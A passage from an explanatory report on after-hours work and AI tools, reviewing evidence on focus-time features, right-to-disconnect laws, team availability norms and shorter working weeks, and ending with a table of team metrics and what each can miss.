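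*Focus Time* (Saha and Iqbal, 2023) describes a smaller, six-week experiment run in 2022. Fifteen people used a Microsoft calendar feature that could block up to four hours a day and silence notifications, and ten did not. Users reported less stress and found it easier to detach from work. But everyone had volunteered to try the feature and knew whether they had it. The researchers also asked more than two dozen questions about well-being and engagement, so a few differences could easily have arisen by chance. Neither experiment involved AI agents, which people could keep running during a focus window.

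Several countries have introduced a right to disconnect to limit after-hours work. It protects employees who ignore work messages in their free time. Regier (2026), in *Who Benefits From Right-to-Disconnect Legislation in Europe?*, compared office-type workers in five countries that introduced such rules with similar workers in countries that did not. Happiness rose by 0.20 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. Life satisfaction, health and working hours showed no clear change, though the estimate for hours was very imprecise.

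The average depends heavily on France, whose law had been in force longest. When Regier averaged the results by group of countries instead of by time since the law, the effect on happiness almost disappeared. Results were better in France and Belgium, where larger firms have to negotiate the rules with employee representatives, than in Spain, Portugal and Ireland (Ireland has only a non-binding code). This difference supports the critics' view that a rule needs bargaining power behind it. Men generally benefited more than women.

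Ontario's results look more favourable. Work-life balance ratings on the employer-review site Glassdoor improved after the province adopted right-to-disconnect rules for firms with at least 25 workers, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Right to Disconnect Laws Good for Companies?* (2025). The researchers used difference-in-differences, but people choose whether to post a review, and a rating doesn't measure how much someone works.

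A right to disconnect also may not address the reason people work late. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, surveyed employees in Belgium, France, Italy and Spain for *Right to disconnect*. A summary by the Maltese trade union UHM, also titled *Right to disconnect*, reports that almost half regularly worked more than their contracted hours. The most common reason was unfinished tasks, at 37%, while 17% did so mainly because someone had contacted them. Having the right did not appear to make such contact less likely. A worker who prompts an AI tool in the evening is not responding to a manager's message, so a rule against contact wouldn't cover it. A company would have to limit the tools themselves, for instance by having agents hold their results until morning.

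Edvinsson and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the shared norms Ranganathan and Ye propose, though again without AI. At a Swedish government employer, 97 office workers took a course on managing technology and attended a seminar where teams wrote their own rules on availability. Over the next year, they did not on average need less recovery or detach more from work than a comparison group of 70 colleagues. Participants who had needed the most recovery at the start did improve. Shared norms may therefore help workers under the most strain but change little for others.

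The most encouraging evidence is for shorter working weeks at full pay. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies and reports in which hours fell by 10% to 25%. Among those that measured each outcome, work-life balance improved in all, mental health in 82% and general health in 58%. In Portugal, for example, 332 workers at 41 companies reported less fatigue and burnout after six months than a comparison group. But only two of the 15 were randomized trials, five analysed the same group of Swedish workers, and researchers may be more likely to publish good results. Several studies found that women spent more of the extra time on housework and care.

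A four-day week could intensify work if people cram five days' work into four. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that Wen Fan, who led a six-month trial in six countries, had considered this possibility but found that stress and burnout fell. The companies had reorganised their work beforehand, so the result supports cutting hours and tasks together. It doesn't show what would happen if an employer shortened the week and kept raising targets because staff had AI.

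### Signs a team could track

A team should start measuring before it changes anything, so that it can tell whether the changes work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) recommends comparing whole work arrangements before and after, including the checking, repair and coordination that new technology creates, and asking who handles failures and who receives the gains. Team totals are safer than individual scores, because people who expect a manager to judge them by their evening prompts may switch to a personal account.

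| Sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Hours of review and coaching per person | Informal help that nobody records, and reviews that are short only because people approve code unread |
| Tasks outside a person's role | Tasks that people have come to regard as part of their job, and large differences in size |
| Prompts in the evening and at weekends | Use of personal accounts, and time spent reading results or thinking about them |
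| Breaks taken without work | Prompts sent from a phone, and breaks that people report because they think they should have taken them |
| Tasks open at once per person | How much attention each task needs, since one difficult agent can take more than three easy ones |
| Mental fatigue at the end of the week | Causes outside AI; a standard burnout survey is no substitute, because Kellerman warns that it can overlook brain fry |
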